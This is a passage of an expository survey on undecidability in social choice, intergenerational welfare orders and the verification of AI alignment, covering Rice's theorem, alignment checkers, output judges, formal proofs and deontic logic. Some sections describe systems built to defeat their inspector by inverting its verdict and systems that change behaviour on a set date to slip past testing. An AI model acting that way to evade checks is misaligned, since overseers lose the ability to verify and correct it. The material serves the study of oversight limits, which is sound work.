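A computer can still apply any rule for combining the nine members' rankings. If the members never rank two projects equally, they can vote in 6⁹, or 10,077,696, ways, and a table can list the rule's result for each. Kumabe and Mihara (2007) make the same point about yes-or-no votes in *Computability of simple games*. Arrow's theorem implies that every such table breaks at least one of the conditions.

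The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that gives up independence. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs of options that each voter would put in the opposite order, adds up these disagreements, and chooses the ranking with the fewest. For the board, it chooses clinic, road, school, which has 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 disagreements, while every other ranking has at least 12. Suppose all nine members then move the road to the bottom of their lists without changing their minds about the clinic and the school. Kemeny's rule now puts the school first, so the board's ranking of the clinic and the school has reversed only because its members changed their views of the road.

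Kemeny's rule can also take a long time to apply. Ten projects allow 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty allow about 2.4 quintillion. A computer that checks a billion per second needs a few milliseconds for ten projects but 77 years for twenty. A faster method builds the ranking from the top down and stores the best order for each set of projects. It takes only about ten million steps for twenty projects, but even this method would run for more than a thousand years for sixty. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Rules that award points for each place on a ballot also violate independence, but they take almost no time to compute, so the long computing time comes from Kemeny's rule and not from Arrow's theorem.

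Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, see a closer connection with computability. They treat an election's outcome as a code for the ballots, much as Gödel used numbers as codes for statements. The code loses most of the information in the ballots. Certain key facts about the election can be recovered from the outcome alone if there is a dictator, but not otherwise. They use "incomputable" to mean that these facts can't be recovered in this way.

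The two theorems may well share a pattern of proof, since Livson and Prokopenko derive both from paradoxes of self-reference. But a program that has the ballots doesn't need to recover anything from the outcome. Arrow's theorem also leaves nothing unprovable, and Eastaugh shows that even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove it. The comparison therefore doesn't make any voting rule uncomputable. (Livson and Prokopenko do mention an undecidability result of the ordinary kind, by Tanaka, about telling whether certain voting methods have a dictator.)

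### Infinitely many voters

In 1970, Peter Fishburn showed that all of Arrow's conditions can hold together if there are infinitely many voters. No actual election has infinitely many voters, but Kumabe and Mihara suggest that the voters could be all future generations, or that there could be one voter for each combination of a person and a possible state of the world.

Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained in 1972 why infinity makes a difference. Call a coalition decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. They showed that, under unanimity and independence, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, which means that:

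- the coalition of all voters is decisive, and the empty one isn't
- a decisive coalition stays decisive when it gains members
- the overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive
- for every coalition, either it or the coalition of everyone else is decisive.

The property about overlaps is the surprising one. Suppose coalitions A and B are both decisive, and people vote like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
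|---|---|---|---|
| In both A and B | School | Clinic | Road |
| Only in A | Clinic | Road | School |
| Only in B | Road | School | Clinic |
| In neither | Road | Clinic | School |

The group prefers the clinic to the road because everyone in coalition A does, and it prefers the school to the clinic because everyone in coalition B does. It must therefore prefer the school to the road, although only the people who belong to both coalitions agree with that. By independence, their preference decides this pair whatever anyone thinks of the clinic, and a similar argument extends their power to every other pair.

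With finitely many voters, this leads to a dictator. Suppose the smallest decisive coalition has several members, including Ann. Ann alone isn't decisive, since she would then be a smaller decisive coalition, so the group of everyone except Ann is. The overlap of that group with the original coalition is also decisive and has one member fewer, which is a contradiction. So the smallest decisive coalition is a single person, the dictator.

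With infinitely many voters, there may be no smallest decisive coalition. Under a non-dictatorial rule, every coalition that leaves out only finitely many voters is decisive. The rule must also choose between the even-numbered voters and the odd-numbered ones, and make infinitely many further choices of this kind, all consistent with one another. If every set of voters counts as a coalition, proving that such an ultrafilter exists requires adding something like the axiom of choice to the standard axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice says that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even when nobody can say how.

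If the rule must be computable, it must again have a dictator, at least in some societies. Alain Lewis proved a weak version of this in 1988. Under his computable rules, each election has a voter whose strict preferences all prevail, but that voter may differ between elections. In 1997, H. Reiju Mihara proved that a computable rule must have a single dictator in a society whose coalitions are all the sets of voters that a program can recognise. Any non-dictatorial rule for that society could be used to solve the halting problem. He later showed that some of these non-dictatorial rules would be computable for a machine that could look up which programs halt on every input.

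Eastaugh finds the same obstacle in a much simpler society. In a slightly simplified version of the example, voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and there is one election for each program. In the election for program n, voter v runs the program for v steps. If the program has halted by then, the voter ranks the clinic above the road, and otherwise the road above the clinic. Every voter ranks the school last.

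Each voter can fill in the ballot in finite time. If program n halts after 1,000 steps, every voter from number 1,000 onwards prefers the clinic. A non-dictatorial rule must then choose the clinic, because only finitely many voters disagree. If the program never halts, all the voters prefer the road, so by unanimity the rule must choose it. Anyone who could compute the results of these elections could therefore solve the halting problem.

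In each election in this society, either nobody prefers the clinic to the road or all but finitely many voters do. But the ballots are given as a program whose text doesn't show which is the case. Eastaugh also describes a society where every coalition either is finite or leaves out only finitely many voters, and where the coalition's description shows which. A program can then apply a non-dictatorial rule by siding with any coalition that leaves out only finitely many voters. So whether a computable non-dictatorial rule exists can depend on how the votes are written down.

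Even where a computable rule avoids having a dictator, it may not treat all voters alike. Suppose that endlessly many generations vote yes or no on a plan to bury nuclear waste, and that any voting pattern a program can describe may occur. Kumabe and Mihara prove that a computable rule always reaches its verdict on the basis of some finite opening stretch of the votes. (The length can grow without limit from one pattern to another. The housing officer's rule had a fixed deadline because every queue was possible, including those that no program can describe.)

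Suppose this rule accepts the plan if everybody votes yes, and the first 50 votes are enough to determine that result. Suppose it rejects the plan if everybody votes no, and the first 60 votes are enough to determine that. Then the rule accepts the plan if only generations 1 to 50 vote yes, but rejects it if only generations 61 to 110 vote yes. Both cases have 50 yes votes, so the rule gives early generations more power than later ones.

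### Endless generations

Votes only rank options. When economists compare plans for the distant future, they often assume more information, namely a number for each generation's welfare that can be compared with any other generation's. A plan then becomes an infinite utility stream, such as (1, 1, 1, …). A social welfare order is a complete and consistent ranking of all such streams, and two requirements on it have wide support:

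- Anonymity: if two generations swap welfare levels, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.
- Strong Pareto: if at least one generation gains and none loses, the new stream is better.

Anonymity rules out giving less weight to later generations, a practice that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

Consider two plans that each favour every other generation:

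- Odd plan: (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)
- Even plan: (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

The obvious way to compare them is to add up welfare generation by generation.

| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd plan, total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Even plan, total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The stream with the larger running total changes with every generation. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists several explicit criteria for comparing streams. The overtaking criterion prefers a stream whose total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed margin, so it doesn't rank these two. Comparing long-run averages doesn't rank them either, because the totals always differ by one unit, and that difference divided by the number of generations shrinks to zero.

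Other explicit principles do rank the plans, but they disagree. Zame's "patient limit" criterion discounts later welfare by a factor δ per generation and ranks one plan above another if its discounted welfare is higher for every δ close enough to 1. The odd plan wins by δ(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). Zame includes this criterion among those that treat generations equally, but it fails anonymity as he defines it, because it ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 0, …).

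A stronger version of anonymity favours the even plan. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, considers rearrangements that can move infinitely many generations, but only within blocks of a fixed length. Swapping each odd-numbered generation with the next one turns the even plan into (2, 0, 2, 0, …), which is better than the odd plan for generation 1 and the same for everyone else. If we allowed every infinite rearrangement, we could also turn the even plan into (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), which is worse than the odd plan. The even plan would then be both better and worse than the odd plan, so anonymity cannot allow every infinite rearrangement.

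Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some social welfare order satisfies both requirements. His proof starts with the pairs of streams that the requirements already rank and uses the axiom of choice to rank the rest. Lauwers builds such orders from an ultrafilter on the whole numbers that contains no finite set. One stream is better than another if the ultrafilter contains the set of dates at which the first stream's running total is higher. The ranking of the two plans therefore depends only on whether the ultrafilter contains the set of odd numbers or the set of even numbers. It must contain exactly one of them, but no ethical consideration indicates which.

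### Orders that nobody can write down

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no ordering of this sort has an explicit description, and Zame and Lauwers confirmed it in different ways. Zame proves that an order that satisfies anonymity can't be measurable, even if it is required to prefer one stream to another only when every generation is better off. This means that if we drew two streams at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second would be undefined. Without the full axiom of choice, the usual axioms of set theory therefore aren't enough to prove that such an order exists. Even with it, no formula can be proved to define one.

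Zame's paper also stated, incorrectly, that any such order must leave almost all pairs of streams tied. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct an order with almost no ties and show that the mistake doesn't affect the paper's other theorems.

Lauwers needs only two welfare levels, 0 and 1. From each endless list of dates, he constructs two histories. In the first history, good times begin on the first date, end on the second, begin again on the third, and so on. In the second history, they begin on the second date, end on the third, begin again on the fourth, and so on. He then collects all the lists for which the second history is better.

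If we delete the first date from a list in the collection, the old second history becomes the new first one. The new second history is the old first one without its opening period of good times, so it is worse, and the shortened list isn't in the collection. If a list isn't in the collection, deleting suitable dates from it gives a list that is. Mathematicians call a collection like this non-Ramsey, because it breaks the pattern of a theorem that Ramsey also published in 1928. Ramsey's objection to discounting thus leads to a collection that nobody can write down, and whose existence can't be proved without some form of the axiom of choice.

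Here, an order is *non-constructive* if its existence implies that a non-Ramsey set exists, as in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026). *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that complete orders with anonymity and Pareto conditions require more of the axiom of choice than non-Ramsey or non-measurable sets do.

How much of the problem remains depends on which changes the order must rank as improvements. The table combines results collected in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) with results from *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020).

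| Nobody loses, and the gainers include | Is there an explicit order with anonymity? |
|---|---|
| At least one generation | No |
| Infinitely many generations | No |
| A share of generations that stays above some positive level in the long run | Yes, if there are finitely many welfare levels |
| Every generation | Yes for levels 0, 1, 2, …, but no if the levels include all negative whole numbers too |

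The "yes" in the last row comes from a simple rule that ranks plans by their worst-off generation. It ties the odd and even plans because both leave some generation at 0, and it would still tie them if the odd plan raised generation 1 to a welfare level of a million. The answer in the second-to-last row depends on the limit on welfare levels. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) proves that with infinitely many levels, no explicit order exists, even if it only has to rank changes as improvements when they benefit nearly 100% of generations in the long run.

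The axiom of choice can supply an order that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, but not a utility function for an agent to maximise. According to Dubey and colleagues, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function from streams to numbers satisfies both axioms, even with only two welfare levels.

### Non-constructive and uncomputable

Some uncomputable rules are easy to write down, like the robot guard's. Another is "Prefer the plan whose worst-off generation is better off", which is uncomputable because no finite stretch of a plan shows that nobody later will be worse off. Non-dictatorial voting rules for the countable societies that Eastaugh studies are similar. Proving that they always exist requires uncomputable sets but not the axiom of choice. The assumption needed is no stronger than the one used to prove a standard theorem of analysis, that every bounded sequence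 of numbers has a convergent subsequence.

No program can apply a complete order that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto to all streams, even if it can revise its answers or use a lookup table for the halting problem or any higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Such a program would give an explicit description of the order. Every order that can be defined with those resources is measurable, and Zame's theorem shows that no measurable complete order satisfies both conditions.

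These results cover all possible streams, though, and no finite text describes most of them. A planner only has to compare plans that somebody can write down. If we consider only the streams that programs can print, we can explicitly define a complete order without the axiom of choice. We list the programs and go through all the pairs of streams in a fixed sequence. Whenever the two requirements and the earlier decisions don't determine how to rank a pair, we rank the stream with the earlier program higher.

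The resulting order is arbitrary, and no program can apply it. Suppose one plan gives every generation 0. Another gives generation n a 1 if a certain program halts at step n, and gives every other generation 0. The second plan is better by strong Pareto if the program halts, and identical to the first if it never does. A program that compared such plans correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. So for plans that people could describe, the obstacle is uncomputability and has little to do with the axiom of choice.

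### What to give up

A planner could accept an incomplete ranking, such as the one from the overtaking criterion, which respects both requirements. It ranks neither the odd plan nor the even plan above the other, which is a reasonable verdict. A program can apply the criterion to plans that settle into a known repeating pattern of whole-number levels. It compares the totals for one full cycle and, if those are equal, checks whether one plan stays ahead throughout the cycle. A program can't do this for arbitrary plans, because checking a finite number of generations can't show that a lead will last.

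Discounting gives a score that a program can compute to any accuracy, but it violates anonymity. With a factor of 0.9, the odd plan scores about 0.05 higher, only because its first benefit arrives earlier.

Another option is to keep a complete ranking but replace anonymity with a different idea of fairness. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) study one called Strong Equity. If two generations have welfare levels 1 and 10, changing them to 3 and 7 counts as an improvement, because the worse-off generation gains and still has less than the other. For welfare levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, they describe an explicit order that satisfies both Strong Equity and strong Pareto. To compare two plans, it finds the lowest level for which the plans differ in which generations are at or below that level. It then takes the earliest generation that is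 at or below that level in only one plan, and favours the plan in which that generation is above it. It therefore ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), which again favours the earlier generation. If welfare levels can go down forever, any order that satisfies Strong Equity and never treats a change as worse when some generations gain and none lose is non-constructive.

Turning Strong Equity into a numerical score is even harder. With seven welfare levels, Dubey and Laguzzi give a simple formula, but the formula gives the best level the same score as the worst. With eight levels, any such score would imply that a non-Ramsey set exists.

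The planner could also assume that the future is finite. Adding up welfare then gives a complete ranking that satisfies both requirements, and a program can compute it if the levels are whole numbers. But the planner has to know which generation will be the last, because the odd plan has the higher total if that generation is odd-numbered and the even plan does otherwise. If each generation has a 1% chance of being the last, the odd plan is ahead by an expected 0.005 units, because the last generation is slightly more likely to be odd-numbered. The choice matters little here, since the totals are nearly equal. With a million generations, they are 999,999 for the odd plan and 1,000,000 for the even plan.

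## Whether anyone can check that a system judges rightly

A hospital that has settled its rules on disclosure still has to find out whether the program it buys will follow them. The hospital would like an inspector, a second program that reads the code of any such system and reports whether the system follows the rules on every input. Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that is right about every possible system, just as it ruled out the auditors' tool.

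*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes that someone has already written the standard as a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A system counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Adapting Turing's argument about halting, the paper shows that every inspector, meaning a program that checks whether systems are aligned, is wrong about some system. That system runs a copy of the inspector on its own code and then makes the verdict false, giving unacceptable output if the inspector called it aligned and acceptable output if it didn't.

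No supplier would accidentally build a system that contains a copy of its own inspector. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. But a program can be hard to check without containing such a copy. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

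How much an inspector can confirm depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can a program confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never do a certain thing | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Two reports that differ in a single word prove a leak. But if one report stops where the other continues, nobody can always tell whether the shorter one is finished or just slow, which explains the second row.

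All three rules can be checked if they apply only to a program's first T steps, because the checker can run the program for that long and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on at least one program. If the checker were much faster, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

### Systems that always stop

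Melo and colleagues allow that aligned systems may be possible. In the journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they propose that engineers build only systems that are guaranteed to halt, instead of trying to inspect arbitrary ones. A standard neural network qualifies, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is always L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and show each output to the judge.

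Testing a system on every possible input is easy for the hospital's twenty-question form. But for messages of 100 characters, at eight bits per character, the number of runs needed has 241 digits.

The paper claims too much when it says that guaranteed halting also makes a system's other properties decidable. The railway software in Englert and colleagues' dilemma always halts, and quickly, yet no program can always tell whether some sequence of signals would make the software cause harm. The sequences can be any length, so a checker could never try them all. Checking every input works for the neural network because it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

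Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method that doesn't involve checking the network. The system shows each output to the judge before releasing it, and if the judge rejects it, the system releases a fallback answer that the judge is known to accept. In the hospital, the fallback might be "Please ask the ward manager." Every released answer is then acceptable to the judge, provided the network and the judge both halt.

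This guarantee covers one answer at a time. An AI agent runs a language model in a loop, where each output can lead to further actions and inputs. Such an agent might never halt, and answers that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. For example, a relative could learn from one answer which ward the patient is on and from another what that ward treats. A judge would have to see the whole exchange to notice this.

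Melo and colleagues propose making agents halt with a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also consider giving the agent a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because a penalty gives the agent a reason to stop only if the agent maximises that utility function. The inspector can't assume this, since the inspection was meant to find out whether the system pursues the objective its designers gave it.

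They also propose starting with a few components that engineers have proved to be aligned, and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields an endless supply of aligned systems without a general inspector. Such combinations are hard to find for a moral standard. Each of the two answers about the ward is harmless on its own, so two programs that each give a different one could both pass, while a program that combines them would fail.

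### One finite machine or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains even if systems are restricted to finite machines that halt. A checker can exhaustively examine one fixed, finite system, but no program can decide in general whether a safety property holds on all finite systems.

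The reply relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Statements of first-order logic are built from phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any Turing machine M, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of M, including what is on the tape at each moment, how each moment follows from the last, and that M halts at the end. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the statement is true. If M never halts, there is no such structure, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. A program that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case in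 which a machine runs forever, and no program can do that.

Suppose the engineer's railway software simulates some program for as long as the controller's memory allows, and sends a trolley onto the closed track if the simulated program halts. For any fixed amount of memory, a checker could in principle determine whether the software is safe. But the software is safe for every amount of memory only if the simulated program never halts.

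This is a fair objection to anyone who promises a certificate that will stay valid on any hardware. It matters less for a hospital that buys one system for one computer, because the hospital needs the answer only for that computer and can repeat the check when it upgrades. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe on every size of machine. For example, a short proof is enough if the software contains no instruction for sending trolleys onto a closed track.

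The computation needed for checking remains a problem even for one machine. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a fixed finite system against specifications in a sufficiently expressive logic is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no method can avoid exponential time if P and PSPACE differ. That doesn't follow, because a difference between P and PSPACE rules out only polynomial time, and some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

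### When a trait is decidable

Rice's theorem applies only to standards about what a program computes, and a moral standard may also concern how the program computes it. Two programs could give relatives the same answers, while one also writes every patient's diagnosis to a temporary file and then deletes it. A hospital could reasonably reject the program that writes the file, since someone with access to the memory could read it.

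Fox (2024) builds a theory on this distinction in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A trait is any collection of machines. It is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every machine whether it has a given semantic trait, unless all machines have the trait or none do.

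A syntactic property can still be undecidable. "Has an even number of internal states and never approves a forbidden disclosure" is syntactic because adding an unused state to a machine can change whether it has the property without changing what it computes. The property is undecidable because anyone who could decide it could also decide whether any machine ever approves a forbidden disclosure, by first adding an unused state if the machine has an odd number of states. Fox also proves that adding a finite list of exceptions never makes an undecidable property decidable. If the hospital accepts every program that obeys its rules, plus seven named programs that don't, a table can handle the seven, but whether any other program obeys the rules is still undecidable.

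Fox argues that morality is probably syntactic because a moral machine has to decide in time. In Fox's example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If it deliberates too long, it goes over the edge. Any program can be rewritten to give the same answers more slowly, so a trait that includes a deadline depends on more than a program's answers. Such a trait is always syntactic, and Rice's theorem alone doesn't show it is undecidable. Fox therefore leaves open whether a program could recognise moral machines, and criticises an earlier paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues for concluding that no program can tell whether an AI is safely contained.

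Whether the trait "answers by the deadline and never does harm" is decidable depends on the deadline. If the deadline is a fixed number of steps, say a million, the machine can't read more than the first million symbols of its input. A checker can try every possible beginning of that length, so the trait is decidable, although there are enormously many cases. If the deadline grows with the length of the input, the railway software meets it and the trait can be undecidable.

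### Sound, complete and fast

For Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, an ideal checker would have three properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a system that fails the standard.
- Completeness: it certifies every system that meets the standard.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

It is easy to build a checker with any two of three properties: soundness, completeness and speed. A checker that certifies everything is complete and fast, and one that certifies nothing is sound and fast. An exact solver can be sound and complete for a neural network with a limited range of inputs, but it may take exponential time. Agarwal argues that no checker can have all three properties when the standard covers an open-ended range of inputs, and gives two theorems in support.

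The first theorem is that a sound and complete checker can't be fast. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. For ordinary neural networks, it follows from a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues, assuming P and NP differ. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Katz and colleagues proved that even simple questions about the outputs of such networks are NP-complete, meaning they are NP-hard but a program can check a proposed solution quickly.

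Checking the network is difficult because its units can be switched on or off in many combinations. Within each combination, the output follows a linear formula, so a checker can deal with one combination at a time. But with 32 units and at least as many inputs, there can be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and each extra unit can double that number.

Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models. They read a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision, so they can't carry out every possible computation. The relevant obstacle for them is NP-hardness. Checking such a model on every input is possible in principle, but if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments and reads only 1,000 at a time, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs.

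Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying simple properties of one idealised type of transformer, the design behind most language models, can require an exponential amount of memory. Großmann also points out that such results describe the worst case and don't imply that every system or property is hard to check.

An experiment in Agarwal's paper illustrates how much the result of a check depends on the method. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square. A fast, sound checker that tracks only the highest and lowest value each unit could take certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. The output may actually fall below 0.5 in some of those larger regions, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test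 points. An exact check of this network is easy because, with only two inputs, 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the lowest output in each piece is at one of its corners.

### Nine tests and one threshold

Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and fast checker can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs. The paper's main example is a system with a single threshold, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05.

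Suppose a checker tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 and a system with θ = 0.06 both output 1 every time, but only the first is aligned. A sound checker must refuse to certify the second, so it must refuse the first as well. In this example, it rejects every aligned system. For any n tests, the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems can be placed so that a sound checker wrongly rejects a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine tests.

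The theorem's proof assumes that the checker can only try inputs and look at the outputs. But Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, and measures the checker's speed against the length of the system's description. A checker that reads the description can compare θ with 0.05 directly. This comparison takes one step and always gives the right answer, so in the paper's example a checker can be sound, complete and fast.

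Even a checker that can only try inputs does well if it knows where the boundary is. A single test at x = 0.05 gives 1 for every threshold below 0.05 and 0 for all others, so the checker wrongly rejects only a threshold of exactly 0.05. The general bound applies only if someone chooses the boundary after the checker has chosen its tests.

Agarwal also claims that the second obstacle would remain even if P equalled NP. But in the cases that Katz and colleagues studied, it wouldn't remain for a checker that can read the network's internal numbers, because a fast method for NP-complete problems would get the answer from them. So the argument depends mostly on the first theorem. A network's internal numbers don't reveal its behaviour as plainly as θ does, and working out the behaviour from them can take exponential time.

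The second theorem does apply to outsiders who can only send questions to a system, as a hospital does when it rents access to a language model. No finite number of tests can make them certain that the system judges rightly, but they can become confident that it rarely fails. If a system mishandles at least one case in a thousand, the chance that it passes 4,603 randomly chosen cases in a row is below 1%. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a million cases, they need about 4.6 million tests. Even that failure rate may be too high, because a system that gives a billion answers a day would make 1,000 mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tests, so it doesn't cover a system that changes its behaviour on a certain date.

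### Proofs about particular programs

It is still possible, despite these results, to prove that a particular program behaves as it should. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification firm Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

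The proofs cover 239 entry points, where outside data enter a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of a check that the programmers built in. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

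Claude also found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found, then proved the corrected versions safe.

Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the same is true of language models in general, because if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

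This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs. Claude only had to handle 123 libraries written by people trying to make good software, and it could change the code when a proof failed.

### What a proof would have to prove

The specification "exits without a crash" means the same for every library, and a machine can recognise a crash. Claude could even derive its specifications from existing tests. No such specification exists for good moral judgement. Großmann gives three reasons: people disagree about what the standard should be, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to, and the standard changes over time, partly because AI systems influence it.

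A hospital can specify some parts of good judgement as precise rules, such as "Never send a diagnosis to a relative unless the patient's consent is on file." It's possible to prove that a simple program for handling records follows this rule. But the proof assumes that the consent on file is real. It doesn't cover cases where a family pressured the patient into signing or a clerk ticked the wrong box.

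For a system that writes free text, even this rule is hard to state. A message that never names diabetes but reminds a relative to keep the insulin in the fridge still discloses the diagnosis. Pérez-Acle's rule about secrets is a precise alternative. It requires the system to send the relative the same text whatever the diagnosis is. Engineers can guarantee this by never giving the system access to the diagnosis. But that also prevents disclosures the hospital wants to allow, for example when the patient has agreed or someone else is in danger. To permit those, somebody has to write down what counts as agreement and as danger.

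Checking a system's judgement is also difficult because the right judgement can change with facts about the world. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. A proof about the system's code and output would still be valid, because neither has changed, but helping may no longer be right.

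Engineers could instead prove that a system releases no answer unless a judge accepts it. For the filtering system that Melo and colleagues describe, this proof would be short. It would hold for any judge, including a bad one, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

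## Rule-based systems that narrow the question

A judge program that screens every answer needs a standard it can always apply. Designers can ensure this by writing the standard in a language so limited that a program can settle every question expressed in it.

### Doing without "every" and "some"

The hospital could write its disclosure rules in first-order logic, which can express statements about "every patient" or "some relative". But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no program can decide which first-order statements are valid, meaning true whatever objects and relations they describe. Validity is only semi-decidable, so if the rules don't forbid a disclosure, a program looking for a proof that they do may search forever.

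Propositional logic represents a whole sentence, such as "the patient has consented", as a single symbol, and combines symbols only with words like "and", "or", "not" and "if". It leaves out "every" and "some". A program can check every combination of true and false, as it could with the hospital's twenty-question form.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, made obligation decidable in a similar way. He takes "permitted" as basic. An act is forbidden if it isn't permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. Two acts, such as promising someone a book and giving it to them, can be combined in four ways: doing both, doing neither, promising without giving, and giving without promising. A moral code permits or forbids each combination, and von Wright excludes only the code that forbids all four, which leaves 15 possible codes. An act is permitted if at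 least one combination that includes it is permitted.

If we ought to promise the book, and promising it commits us to giving it, then we ought to give it. The duty to promise forbids both combinations without a promise, and the commitment forbids promising without giving, so only doing both can still be permitted. A program can confirm this by checking all 15 possible codes for these two acts. Five acts allow more than four billion codes, so a practical program would take shortcuts, although checking every code would still finish eventually.

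Von Wright noted that once the language includes "somebody" and "everybody" again, the decision problem is solvable "for many interesting cases, but not for all cases". Stenseke surveys a logic that can express who sees to it that something happens, and even a fragment of that logic is undecidable. Some designers therefore restrict the language further. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) starts from a logic in which only single acts can be obligatory or forbidden. This logic can express "must attend", but it needs a separate symbol for "must attend or send a deputy". The restriction reduces reasoning about obligations to ordinary propositional reasoning.

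### A promise and an emergency

Suppose Maya has promised to attend a meeting, and a colleague collapses as she is leaving for it. One rule requires her to keep the promise, and another requires her to stay and help, which means missing the meeting. In von Wright's logic the same act can't be both obligatory and forbidden, so no moral code satisfies both rules here. A statement follows from a set of rules if it is true in every code that satisfies them. Since no code satisfies these two rules, every statement follows from them, including "Maya must set fire to the canteen".

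Someone could write the exception into the promise rule, but promises have many exceptions. Kaewsawee and colleagues (2026) designed *PolicyKG*, a system that uses language models to translate institutions' policies into formal rules and constantly has to deal with exceptions. They note that standard deontic logic handles exceptions awkwardly and that the established response is defeasible deontic logic. Under that logic, a rule's conclusion holds unless an opposing rule that is no weaker also applies.

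Maya's case then looks like this:

- Facts: Maya promised to attend. There is an emergency.
- Promise rule: if she promised to attend, she must attend.
- Emergency rule: if there is an emergency, she must not attend (because she must stay and help).
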